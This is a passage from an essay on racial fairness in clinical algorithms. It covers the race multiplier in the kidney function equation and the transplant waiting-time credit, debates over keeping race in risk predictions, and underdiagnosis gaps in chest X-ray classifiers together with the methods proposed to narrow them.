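In England, the NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent organisation that works on ethnic inequalities in health, has been asking for more attention to race. It published *Towards Trustworthy, Equitable AI in the NHS* in September 2026, after a national roundtable in July and alongside a national commission's recommendations on regulating AI in health care. In *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026), the Observatory says that AI across the health service must embed racial equity and that patients from diverse communities need to take part early.

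The main difference is that the Observatory can only make recommendations, while section 92.210 is binding on American hospitals. Involving patients early might well have helped with the care-management algorithm. Patients need no training in statistics to know that people can be very ill and cost their insurer little, and those who had struggled to see a specialist could have told the developer so before it chose cost as the outcome.

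## Race in the kidney function equation and the transplant waiting list

Until recently, American laboratories estimated kidney function with an equation that used the patient's race, unlike the care-management algorithm, which disadvantaged Black patients without using it. The equation gave a Black patient a healthier-looking estimate than a white patient with the same blood test result. Because that estimate helps determine when a patient can start waiting for a transplant, the difference could delay a Black patient's start by years.

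### A small model with race as an input

Muscles produce a waste product called creatinine, which healthy kidneys filter out of the blood. As the kidneys fail, creatinine builds up, so a blood test gives doctors a rough idea of how well they are working. What doctors want to know is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly means injecting a substance and tracking how fast it leaves the body, which takes hours. Researchers did this for several thousand people and fitted an equation that estimates the result from creatinine and a few other facts. The 2009 version, known as CKD-EPI, is

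eGFR = 141 × min(c/κ, 1)^α × max(c/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

Here c is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. In someone with failing kidneys, c is well above κ, so the term with α equals 1 and has no effect.

For a man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.69, the equation gives an estimate of 18.0. If the laboratory records him as Black, it multiplies this by 1.159 and reports 20.9. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that people with advanced kidney disease in the United States can begin to accrue waiting time for a transplant once their estimate has fallen to about 20. The transplant network's policy requires an estimate of 20 or lower, so this man qualifies if he is white but not if he is Black. If he is Black, he must wait until the estimate without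 the multiplier reaches about 17.3. If that estimate falls by 2 points a year, he starts accruing time about 16 months later than he would if he were white.

The multiplier came from studies from the 1990s in which Black participants had higher creatinine levels. Researchers attributed the difference to greater muscle mass. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* (2026) calls that explanation a misconception and a stereotype. Some of the studies also had few Black participants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

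The equation is a very simple statistical model. Its developers fitted it to past cases and kept race as a variable because it improved the fit. A neural network with race among its inputs could learn much the same adjustment, but nobody could read it as a single number such as 1.159. With either model, someone has to decide whether one patient's prediction should depend on the average of a racial group.

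Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. Without the race term, the participants' estimated kidney function fell below 20 significantly sooner. Commonly used estimates also matched directly measured kidney function poorly, so the strict limit of 20 was being applied to an imprecise estimate, with or without the race term.

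### Removing race and restoring lost time

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race. The following year they recommended a new equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex. The table compares the two versions for a man of 50.

| Creatinine | 2009 equation, not Black | 2009 equation, Black | 2021 equation, anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
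| 3.69 | 18.0 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| 3.53 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 20.2 |

The new estimates lie between the two old ones. The Black man in the first row now qualifies, but the white man in the second row no longer does, and has to wait until his kidneys get slightly worse. Discussions of the change usually mention only the first effect.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating organs in the United States, banned race-based estimates from 27 July 2022. This helped new patients, but Black candidates already on the list still had the later starting dates that the old equation had given them. In December 2022 the network's board therefore voted unanimously to restore the lost time, according to UNOS's *Implementation notice*. (UNOS, the United Network for Organ Sharing, has long run the network under a federal contract.)

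*Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) explains the remedy. Every kidney transplant programme had a year from 5 January 2023 to check its whole waiting list for eligible candidates. A candidate qualifies if the network's records list them as Black or African American and a document shows a kidney function estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or lower if race had been left out of the calculation. Many laboratories used to print two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, and a report showing both is sufficient evidence. Programmes must still check every newly registered candidate.

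### What happened to transplant rates

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the main national study in March 2026, covering 181,314 candidates. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates gained waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025. They gained 51,061 years in total, with a median of 1.7 years and a mean of about 2.4. The mean is higher because a minority gained far more than the rest.

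The researchers estimated the trend in transplants before the policy and looked for a break when it began. The rate for Black candidates jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, then fell by 0.10 a month. The rate for all other candidates rose by 0.6, which was not statistically significant, then fell by the same amount each month. HCPLive quotes a kidney specialist who thinks the gains flattened because the policy had made up for a historical wrong and other barriers remained. That may be right, but the equal declines suggest a common cause and don't show that the benefit to Black candidates wore off.

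By June 2025, 7,484 of the candidates who gained waiting time had received a kidney, though many would eventually have reached the front of the queue anyway.

The network's own monitoring is less conclusive than it looks. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared people who joined the list in the year before the ban with those who joined in the year after, measuring their chance of getting a kidney from a deceased donor within a year of joining.

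| Group | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% | 3.2 |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% | 3.3 |
| White | 20.6% | 21.8% | 1.2 |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% | 0.9 |

Asian candidates never had the multiplier and received no credit, yet their chances improved as much as those of Black candidates. A before-and-after comparison therefore can't show that the policy caused the improvement. Khazanchi's study is better evidence because it found a change among Black candidates when the policy took effect, but not among other candidates.

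### A general wrong and an individual remedy

The old equation applied the same multiplier to every Black patient, whether a marathon runner or a frail woman of 80, regardless of muscle mass. The transplant network used each Black candidate's laboratory reports to calculate how much waiting time that candidate had lost, and credited them accordingly.

The kidney equation was simple enough that anyone can reverse the race adjustment in an old result by dividing it by 1.159, and see whether the result would have been 20 or lower. Few people harmed by a faulty model could learn so exactly how it affected them. A woman whose cancer ADNEX missed, for example, can't learn from the error rates whether a better model would have found it.

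The equation used race to predict something about a patient's body, whereas the remedy uses it to identify the people to whom laboratories applied the rule. Commenters on the policy worried that programmes might exclude candidates of mixed background. The credit corrects the wrong done by this rule, not disadvantage in general, so a wealthy Black patient with complete records can gain two years of waiting time while a poor white patient whose doctor referred him late gains none. It leaves the wider distribution of kidneys to other policies.

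Whether Black patients gain waiting time depends heavily on their laboratory records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* looked at 274 Black patients at one transplant centre who were eligible for review. Of these, 109 gained between a month and 21 years, while 104 did not have the required laboratory results. The other 61 had already received a transplant, left the list or died. Nationally, 27% of Black candidates benefited, according to *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026).

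Some of the candidates who gained no waiting time had not lost any. Others first learned of their disease when their kidneys failed, or had their tests done years ago in another health system. Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*, describes research by Jesse Schold, who found that the share of candidates gaining time varied between centres. Some centres may have searched harder for old test results. Schold also points out that patients with better access to care probably had more old results to find.

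The remedy therefore does least for the people with the least care, and Powers and Faden would consider their lack of care the more urgent injustice. It can even set them back, because the National Academies note that kidney allocation ranks candidates mainly by waiting time, so a Black patient without records falls behind every patient who gains a credit. Khazanchi told Oza that this means some inequities "might be actually getting a little bit worse." The network could give a flat credit to Black candidates whose records are missing, but some of them would have lost no time, and crediting them by mistake would make other people on the list wait longer.

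### The people who move down

OPTN assures patients in a leaflet that their waiting time "will not decrease for any reason". This is true, but a patient's place in the queue also depends on other patients' waiting times. Suppose a white candidate qualified in March 2020 and a Black candidate qualified in September 2020, but the Black candidate would have qualified in January 2019 without the multiplier. The credit moves the Black candidate ahead of the white candidate, who loses a place through no fault of his own.

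His complaint is weaker than it seems, because without the multiplier he would have been second all along. He is in a similar position to a customer whose bank takes back someone else's money that it had paid into her account. But he can reasonably say that other people benefited more. Some patients who were ahead of the Black candidate only because of the multiplier have already had transplants and will keep their kidneys, so the correction sets back only people who are still waiting.

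An editorial on Khazanchi's study said that it debunked "zero-sum concerns", since transplants for other groups did not fall. Khazanchi was more careful, and warned that the supply of kidneys may have grown. The network's figures support this caution, since total transplants rose from 49,296 in the two years before the ban to 54,621 in the two years after it. White patients received 845 more than before, although their share dropped from 42.6% to 40.0%. Black patients' share rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 980 transplants over the two years. Part of this increase reflects a rise in the number of Black patients joining the list, but any kidneys they received because of the credit would otherwise have gone to someone else. Because supply grew, other groups gained less than they would have, instead of losing outright. Since the credit still came at the expense of other patients, the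 case for it has to rest on who should have been first in line.

### Challenges in court and in Washington

So far the network has strengthened the policy. OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) announced new rules that took effect on 10 September 2025. Hospitals must now have a written procedure for confirming candidates' race and searching for old records, and must tell each candidate whether they qualify. They had until 11 September 2026 to notify everyone who had joined the list since January 2024. Many hospitals objected to the work of contacting past registrants, but the network's committee decided that patients' understanding mattered more. In June 2026, Schold described the policy as still in place.

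A federal change that same month affected a rule for a payment model called Increasing Organ Transplant Access, but did not repeal the network's separate waiting-time policy. The Federalist's *Trump Admin Ends Biden’s Organ-Transplant-By-Race Policy* (2026) reported that the government had stopped requiring hospitals to consider race when deciding who could get a kidney. America First Legal, a conservative group, had argued that the payment model violated civil rights law, according to Fox News' *RFK Jr. calls for reforms to organ donation system practices*.

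The lawsuits over the equation itself come from Black patients seeking compensation for the time they lost. At least ten people have sued UNOS since 2023, according to Word In Black (2026), and in September 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss two of the claims. The Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a judge in Los Angeles was considering whether to let one case go ahead on behalf of thousands of patients.

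Courts have reached different results under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. A Tennessee court rejected a Title VI claim against UNOS on the ground that UNOS received no "Federal financial assistance", according to the case-summary site Midpage. *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a Georgia judge let a Black veteran's Title VI claim proceed. The government's decision in July 2026 to stop enforcing Title VI against unintended effects matters less here than for the care-management algorithm, because the multiplier was explicitly based on race.

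The credit also uses race explicitly, so someone could challenge it as unfair to candidates who are not Black. The network's best defence would probably be that it calculates each candidate's credit individually. Black candidates gain time only if they have a document showing that a race-based estimate caused a delay.

### The case for keeping race in a prediction

None of this settles whether race should have been in the equation. In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2022), the economist Charles Manski concluded that leaving race out of risk assessments would harm patients of all races, a conclusion he called disturbing. His argument is about individual patients. A doctor can always ignore an extra fact about a patient, so knowing it can't make the best available decision worse on average, and if the fact helps predict illness, it will sometimes make the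 decision better.

Diabetes screening shows how every group can end up worse off. Suppose that screening is worthwhile only for people with at least a 1.5% chance of having undiagnosed diabetes, and that groups A and B are equally common at every weight.

| | Risk in A | Risk in B | Risk without group | Decision without group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower weight | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.4% | Screen nobody |
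| Higher weight | 2.6% | 1.0% | 1.8% | Screen everybody |

A doctor who knows the group would screen everyone in A and nobody in B. If the doctor doesn't know the group, lighter people in A miss a screening they need, and heavier people in B get one that isn't worthwhile. This pattern is realistic because Asian Americans tend to develop diabetes at lower weights than white Americans. A model without race therefore understates the risk for many Asian patients and overstates it for many white ones.

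This is a strong objection to removing race from every model as a matter of principle. It doesn't depend on any claim about genes, and the patients who miss out may well belong to a minority. Someone who defends a race-free screening rule has to explain to the lighter patients in A why they should go without a test that would benefit them.

But the argument assumes that doctors use the prediction to choose what is best for each patient. They do this when screening patients and choosing drug doses, which often depend on kidney function. On a waiting list, the estimate determines who goes first. Moving one candidate up moves another down, so a more accurate estimate can't benefit everyone, and the question becomes who should bear the remaining errors.

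### How much is lost, and by whom

Even for screening, the loss from leaving out race may be small. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), Madison Coots, Sharad Goel and colleagues found that including race and ethnicity made risk estimates substantially more accurate but improved decisions only a little. The vast majority of people got the same recommendation either way. Those whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where screening and not screening are about equally good.

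In the invented example, screening 1,000 lighter people in A would find 20 cases. The 1.5% threshold implies that the burden of screening 1,000 people equals the benefit of finding 15 cases, so the net loss from not screening them is worth 5 cases, not 20. Coots and colleagues make a good case that such losses are often modest, but a small average loss can still include a serious one for someone whose diabetes goes unnoticed. Their argument also applies only where everyone above the threshold can have the test. When places are scarce, a small change in estimated risk can decide who gets one.

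Another reply is that a racial category has no direct effect on creatinine. At most it correlates with things that do, such as muscle, diet and perhaps ancestry, and it is a poor guide to any of them in one person. Manski could accept this and still say that a poor guide is better than none. The reply is most convincing when doctors can measure something better. Cystatin C, another substance in the blood, depends less on muscle. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) found that using both substances gave more accurate estimates than creatinine alone, with smaller differences between Black and other participants, though it requires an extra test.

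Where laboratories measure only creatinine, estimates of GFR will be wrong for some patients. Inker and colleagues compared the estimates with directly measured GFR and found these median errors.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

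The participants included many people with much healthier kidneys than transplant candidates, so errors near the limit of 20 are probably smaller. Even so, the 2021 equation is about as far off for Black patients as the old one, but in the other direction, and it is less accurate for everyone else. There is little reason to prefer it on average accuracy alone.

The direction of the error matters because an estimate that is too high delays a transplant, while one that is too low can lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug or turn away a healthy kidney donor. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to have kidney failure, yet they are less likely to get a transplant. On the group-level reading, these disparities are a good reason to accept errors that send Black patients to specialists too early instead of too late. They are a weaker reason when the same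 estimate is used to set a chemotherapy dose, and a hospital can order a cystatin C test before making such a decision.

### Lungs and births

Whether removing race from an equation helps a Black patient depends on what the result is used for, and lung function equations show this even more clearly than the kidney equation. The older lung equations set a lower normal lung capacity for Black people, so a Black worker with damaged lungs could be classed as normal and fail to qualify for disability payments. *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao et al., 2024) estimated that race-neutral equations could raise annual payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion and cut payments to white veterans by about $0.5 billion, while predicting symptoms and deaths about as accurately as before. But the same change makes some Black patients look too ill for a job that requires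 healthy lungs, or for an operation to remove a lung tumour.

The choice was easier with the score that predicts the chance of vaginal birth after a caesarean. It gave lower predictions for Black and Hispanic women, which could lead doctors to steer them towards another caesarean. In 2021 its developers published a version that leaves out race and ethnicity and includes treated high blood pressure, and it predicted about as well. Manski's objection has little force when a medical variable can replace race with little loss of accuracy.

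Other specialties are also moving to remove race from their clinical tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). But dozens of tools still use race. These three cases suggest that hospitals should judge each tool by the decision it informs.

### Evidence that exists because of injustice

Sometimes a variable predicts illness or treatment failure only because society has treated people badly. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) proposes a test for such cases. The test is to ask why the evidence predicts an outcome, imagine a similar world without the relevant injustice, and check whether the evidence would still predict the outcome there.

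They apply the test to an algorithm that rations a scarce drug according to how likely patients are to benefit. A genetic variant that stops the drug from working passes, because it would have the same effect in a just society. Type 2 diabetes also passes if it makes the drug less effective. Injustice may explain why some communities have more diabetes, but the drug would still work less well in anyone who had it. Unstable housing fails the test. It predicts poor results because patients miss appointments or have nowhere to store their medicine, and a fairer society would help them with both.

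When evidence fails, Loi and colleagues would be cautious about using it to impose burdens, and they oppose using it to deny treatment to patients who could benefit with support. But they see an additional reason to use it to direct help. A hospital shouldn't refuse the drug to a patient because she has no stable home, but it should use that fact to offer her transport or a case manager. Likewise, if past injustice has raised the risk of diabetes in a minority community, that strengthens the case for offering its members a prevention programme.

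This test draws finer distinctions than a rule that keeps or bans race everywhere. In the diabetes example, it would support screening the lower-weight patients in group A if injustice explained their higher risk. It also gives a reason to distrust the old caesarean score, which used an unexplained racial correlation and could discourage women from an option they wanted. But the test is hard to apply because it requires knowing why a variable is predictive. The kidney multiplier might pass if the differences in creatinine come from ancestry and would fail if they come from diet or deprivation, but nobody has fully explained those differences.

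The waiting-time credit fits the principle well. A candidate's race is evidence of lost time only because laboratories applied a race-based rule, and the network uses that evidence to help the people who lost time. But kidneys are scarce, so helping one patient means withholding a kidney from another, and the distinction between helping and withholding can't justify the credit alone. The credit is defensible because it restores the place on the list that the candidate should already have had. A policy that moved Black patients up the list because they face a higher risk of kidney failure would also use race to help patients, but it would have to be justified separately to the patients it moved down.

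## Chest X-ray classifiers that miss disease more often in some groups

Unlike the kidney equation, which took a patient's race as an input, a chest X-ray classifier receives only an image. Its error rates can still differ by race, sex, age and type of insurance. These classifiers are neural networks that learn from hundreds of thousands of X-rays to recognise conditions such as fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung. A hospital might use one for triage, so that radiologists read the most worrying images first. A sick patient whom the classifier labels healthy would then wait longer for a radiologist to read their X-ray.

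### Who gets labelled healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured how often classifiers miss disease in different groups. They used three public datasets: MIMIC-CXR (371,858 images from a Boston hospital), CheXpert (223,648 from Stanford) and ChestX-ray14 (112,120 from the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health). They also combined the three into a fourth dataset. They trained a network on each dataset to predict a list of conditions and the label "no finding", which means that none of the conditions is present. They did not give the network the patient's race, sex, age or insurance.

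They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of sick people whom the model labels "no finding", using one threshold for everybody. It equals 1 minus the sensitivity for disease of any kind. (The paper calls it a false positive rate, because "no finding" counts as the positive result.)

In MIMIC-CXR, the only dataset with data on race and insurance, the rate of missed disease was higher for women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and the combined data. In ChestX-ray14, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, but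 that dataset has few images of people over 80, and the hospital it came from admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying.

Groups with more underdiagnosis had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were wrongly calling these patients healthy, rather than making more mistakes of every kind. They also found that a "no finding" result was more reliable for women and younger people, even though the models missed disease more often in these groups. An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows how both can be true.

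| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| People with disease | 200 | 700 |
| Sick people labelled healthy | 60 (30%) | 105 (15%) |
| People without disease | 800 | 300 |
| Healthy people labelled healthy | 720 (90%) | 210 (70%) |
| "Healthy" labels that are wrong | 60 of 780 (8%) | 105 of 315 (33%) |

A sick younger patient is twice as likely to be overlooked as a sick older patient, but a younger patient labeled "healthy" is much less likely to be ill than an older patient with the same label. For triage, where the harm is a delay for someone who is ill, the first comparison seems the right one. If the hospital used the label to send people home, older patients would also have a strong complaint.

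### Why the cause is hard to identify

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in a published reply, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, that the experiment could not show whether the models were biased. They listed three ways the groups' data might differ. There are more white patients than others, and the groups differ in age (population shift). Disease is more common in some groups (prevalence shift). Doctors may also have overlooked disease more often in some groups, which would make the labels wrong (annotation shift).

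The differences in prevalence are large. In CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 7% of white women and 9% of Black women over 40, but to 15% and 21% of those under 40. A network can learn these differences because X-rays contain signs of the patient's age, sex and race. Suppose a pattern is four times as common in healthy women as in sick ones. Given the percentages above, a white woman over 40 whose X-ray shows the pattern has a 23% chance of being healthy, and a Black woman under 40 with the same pattern has a 52% chance. With a threshold of 50%, only the second woman gets the "healthy" label. Even if the model's probabilities were right for both groups, it would miss more of the young Black women who are ill. The race multiplier in the kidney equation had a similar effect.

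Wrong labels cause a different problem: they can make the test results wrong about whether a model is fair, because the researchers tested the models on data with the same flaws as the training data. As with the unrecorded heart disease in women, a model that misses the same cases as the doctors will look accurate. If 100 women have a disease and their doctors noticed it in 80, a model that finds all 100 will appear to raise 20 false alarms.

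Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had warned that the labels might be biased, partly because software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) had a radiologist check 1,200 reports that the software had labelled "no finding". Only 64.1% of the labels were correct. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was worst for patients over 80 and best for those aged 18 to 40. Extraction errors may explain some of the differences by age, and probably less of those by race. The radiologist read only the reports, so this check could not detect disease that the original radiologist had missed.

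Bernhardt and colleagues don't say that the models are fair. Their reply is convincing about what causes the gaps, but it is a weaker reason to disregard them, since a patient who waits longer with a collapsed lung is harmed whatever the cause. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A hospital can often correct for differences in prevalence by changing the threshold at which the model flags disease, but if the labels are wrong, doctors may have to label the data again.

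### Three ways to narrow a gap

The first method adds a fairness penalty to training, much as Zink and Rose did for insurance payments. The network minimises its average error plus λ times the difference between groups. One version compares the average score of sick people in each group with the average for all sick people, and does the same for healthy people. Another trains a second network to predict a patient's group from the score, and trains the first to make those predictions less accurate. Either penalty falls by the same amount whether the worse-served group's results improve or the better-served group's results get worse.

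Developers can instead leave the network unchanged and give each group its own threshold. If women's scores run 0.1 below men's at the same level of illness, a threshold of 0.4 for women and 0.5 for men removes the difference. This takes little work, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see several problems. The hospital needs to know each patient's group, racial categories have unclear boundaries, and small groups have too few cases to set a reliable threshold. Separate thresholds can easily equalise sensitivity, but equalising false alarms as well may require making some decisions worse at random.

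Worst-group training aims to improve results for whichever group has the largest error. After each batch of images, a method called GroupDRO multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × error), where η controls how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have errors of 0.6 and 0.4, then with η = 1 their weights become 0.55 and 0.45, and mistakes in the first group count more in training.

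Zhang and colleagues compared these kinds of methods, except separate thresholds, with training the network on equal numbers of images from each group. No method did significantly better than this balancing for the worst-served group. Large penalties closed the gaps in sensitivity and false alarms between ethnic groups, but they made the models worse at ranking patients and their probabilities less accurate. No group gained on any measure of overall quality, and any rise in sensitivity came with more false alarms.

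Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR for *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* and found that error rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, some corrections closed a gap of about 20 points, and the corrected models ranked patients about as well as before. But fairer models were often worse by other measures. For the "no finding" label, narrowing the gap in error rates widened the gap in calibration.

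The improvements also failed to carry over reliably to other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of condition and patient characteristic, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston had only a weak positive correlation with fairness elsewhere. One uncorrected model, trained at Stanford, missed disease about equally often in women and men there. On the Boston data, the share of sick patients it labelled healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. The models that stayed fairest were usually those whose internal features contained the least information about patients' groups. Each hospital therefore has to run its own fairness test, because a developer's result is weak evidence of how fair the model will be there.

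### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work suggests that, for race, much of the problem comes from the choice of threshold, the score above which a model reports disease. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models in the Boston and Stanford hospitals separately. No model ranked sick patients above healthy ones significantly better for one race than for another in either hospital. But in Boston, the false alarm rate differed significantly by race for 107 models, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition. At Stanford, it differed significantly for 54 models, with a median gap of 6. Training on equal numbers of images from each race did not change the pattern.

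The researchers sensibly recommend checking thresholds before retraining a model, but they didn't test whether new thresholds would remove the gaps. The study could also have missed moderate differences in ranking, because in Boston a typical gap in AUROC had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant. It looked at single conditions instead of "no finding", so it doesn't directly repeat the 2021 experiment. The study found no significant racial difference in sensitivity within either hospital. Differences by age are harder to correct, because within hospitals 64 of the 117 models ranked patients significantly better at some ages than at others, and adjusting the threshold doesn't change how a model ranks patients.

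The problem persists in newer kinds of model. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined a model that learns from images and text together. On MIMIC-CXR, the model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) extends such checks to rare conditions, covering both how patients are ranked and the decisions made at a threshold.

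Researchers are still proposing fixes. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports fairer results across combined demographic groups on four CheXpert tasks, after making the network's internal features depend less on demographics. CMAC-MMD, a method described by Yupeng Zhang, Adam Dunn and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, attracted attention in August 2026 because it seemed to narrow gaps without worsening overall performance. It makes a model's confidence similar across combined groups during training, and doesn't require a patient's group after training. According to Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026), the gap in sensitivity for skin lesions fell from 50 points to 26, while AUROC rose from 0.94 to 0.97. For glaucoma, the gap fell from 41 points to 31 and AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.72.

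This is good evidence that fairness and overall accuracy need not conflict, at least for skin and eye images. But a smaller gap and a higher AUROC don't establish that the worst-served patients gained. If two groups start with sensitivities of 95% and 45%, a repair could change them to 96% and 70%, or to 71% and 45%. Both changes reduce the gap from 50 points to 26, but the second doesn't improve sensitivity for the worse-served group. AUROC could rise in either case, since it doesn't depend on the threshold. Anyone judging a repair needs each group's sensitivity and false-alarm rate before and after it.

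### When a gap is fair and when equality isn't

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even with unlimited data, the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups whose members differ in their circumstances or illnesses. Suppose everyone's risk of disease is either 80% or 20%, a model predicts each person's risk correctly, and the hospital flags only the people at 80%. The hospital will miss a larger share of cases in a group where a larger proportion of people are at 20%.

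| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 80% risk | 100 | 50 |
| People at 20% risk | 100 | 200 |
| People with the disease | 100 | 80 |
| Cases found | 80 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

The hospital treats people with the same risk identically, and a flag is right 80% of the time in both groups. Sensitivity differs because a larger share of the people with the disease in group B show few signs of it.

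Pfohl and colleagues recommend a controlled comparison to test whether a gap has this kind of explanation. An auditor reweights the patients so that the groups match on some characteristic, then measures performance again. In the example, group A has one low-risk person for every high-risk person, and group B has four. If the auditor counts each low-risk person in A four times, the model finds 80 of 160 cases, or 50%, the same as in B.

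Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. A badly trained model can pass such a test if it performs equally badly for similar patients in both groups. Explaining a gap also doesn't justify it. If B's patients show fewer signs because their clinics have old X-ray machines, the gap may not come from a flaw in the model, but Powers and Faden would still see an injustice, and the remedy would be better machines.

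Equal performance can also hide unfairness, because labels can be wrong and because the data include only people who got an X-ray. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients are less likely than white patients to get diagnostic imaging in emergency departments. Even if the classifier is equally sensitive for both groups, more sick people in one group can then go without help, as with the flagged patients who had no transport to a specialist. An auditor who tests the classifier only on the X-rays will not find this gap.

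### The levelling-down objection

If a regulator required equal sensitivity for groups A and B, the hospital could comply by finding only 50 of A's 100 cases. Thirty more people in A would go undiagnosed, and nobody in B would benefit. The earlier three-model example had the same problem.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the objection its best-known form. In his example, half of a population is blind. Blinding everyone else would make people equal, so anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that this would be an improvement in one respect. They can add that it would be terrible overall. The objection is that it would not be better in any respect, because it would be worse for some people and better for no one. The objection assumes that one situation can't be better than another, even in one way, unless it is better for somebody.

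Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell applied the objection to machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). Most fairness measures record only the gap between groups, so a model's score improves equally whether the gap narrows by harming one group or by helping the other. Making a model worse is usually easier than making it better, so methods that optimise these measures often level down. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that researchers have in effect adopted strict equality by default, without reporting who loses or defending the loss. They propose instead the minimum level for every group described earlier, which they call "levelling up".

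The heavy penalties that Zhang and colleagues tested fit this description, since they produced equality while making the models worse for all groups. But the objection applies only to some ways of closing a gap. Yang and colleagues found corrections that reduced performance much less within one hospital, and lowering B's threshold would raise B's sensitivity without changing A's.

### What egalitarians can say

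Many egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several. The philosopher Larry Temkin, for example, can say that blinding people would improve equality but be far worse for their well-being, so nobody should do it. This answers the charge that egalitarians would recommend atrocities. It helps less in machine learning, where a developer who chooses λ has to decide how many missed diagnoses a smaller gap is worth. If the gap harms nobody beyond the missed cases themselves, it is hard to see why reducing it would be worth any additional missed diagnoses.

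Temkin also rejects the principle that nothing can be better unless it is better for someone. Many people think it is bad if a murderer prospers, even when punishment would help no one. That is a fair point about justice in general, but patients in group A have done nothing wrong, and the classifier did not reach 80% sensitivity for them by lowering its sensitivity for group B.

A more promising reply is that equality sometimes benefits the worse off, because triage is partly a competition for places in a queue. Suppose ten sick people from each group are waiting, and a classifier flags nine from A and six from B. If it flagged only six from A, the four people it missed in B would have three fewer patients ahead of them. Equalising would then help someone, so it would not strictly be levelling down. But those four people would each move up only three places, while three sick people in A would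 lose their priority. Flagging three more people from B would do far more good.

Other egalitarians care mainly about whether people relate to one another as equals. They can object to a gap in missed diagnoses because it signals that a hospital cares less about some patients. But levelling down can also express contempt. In the 1960s, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents swim together. The closures made access equal without showing anyone respect.

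The best practical defence of strict equality is that a company barred from selling a classifier until the gap closes might pay to collect data it would otherwise have done without. I find this plausible when improvement is feasible and the old standard of care is good. Otherwise, patients in both groups go without a useful tool. A regulator could apply the same pressure by setting a minimum standard for every group and raising it over time.

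### Priority, sufficiency and better data

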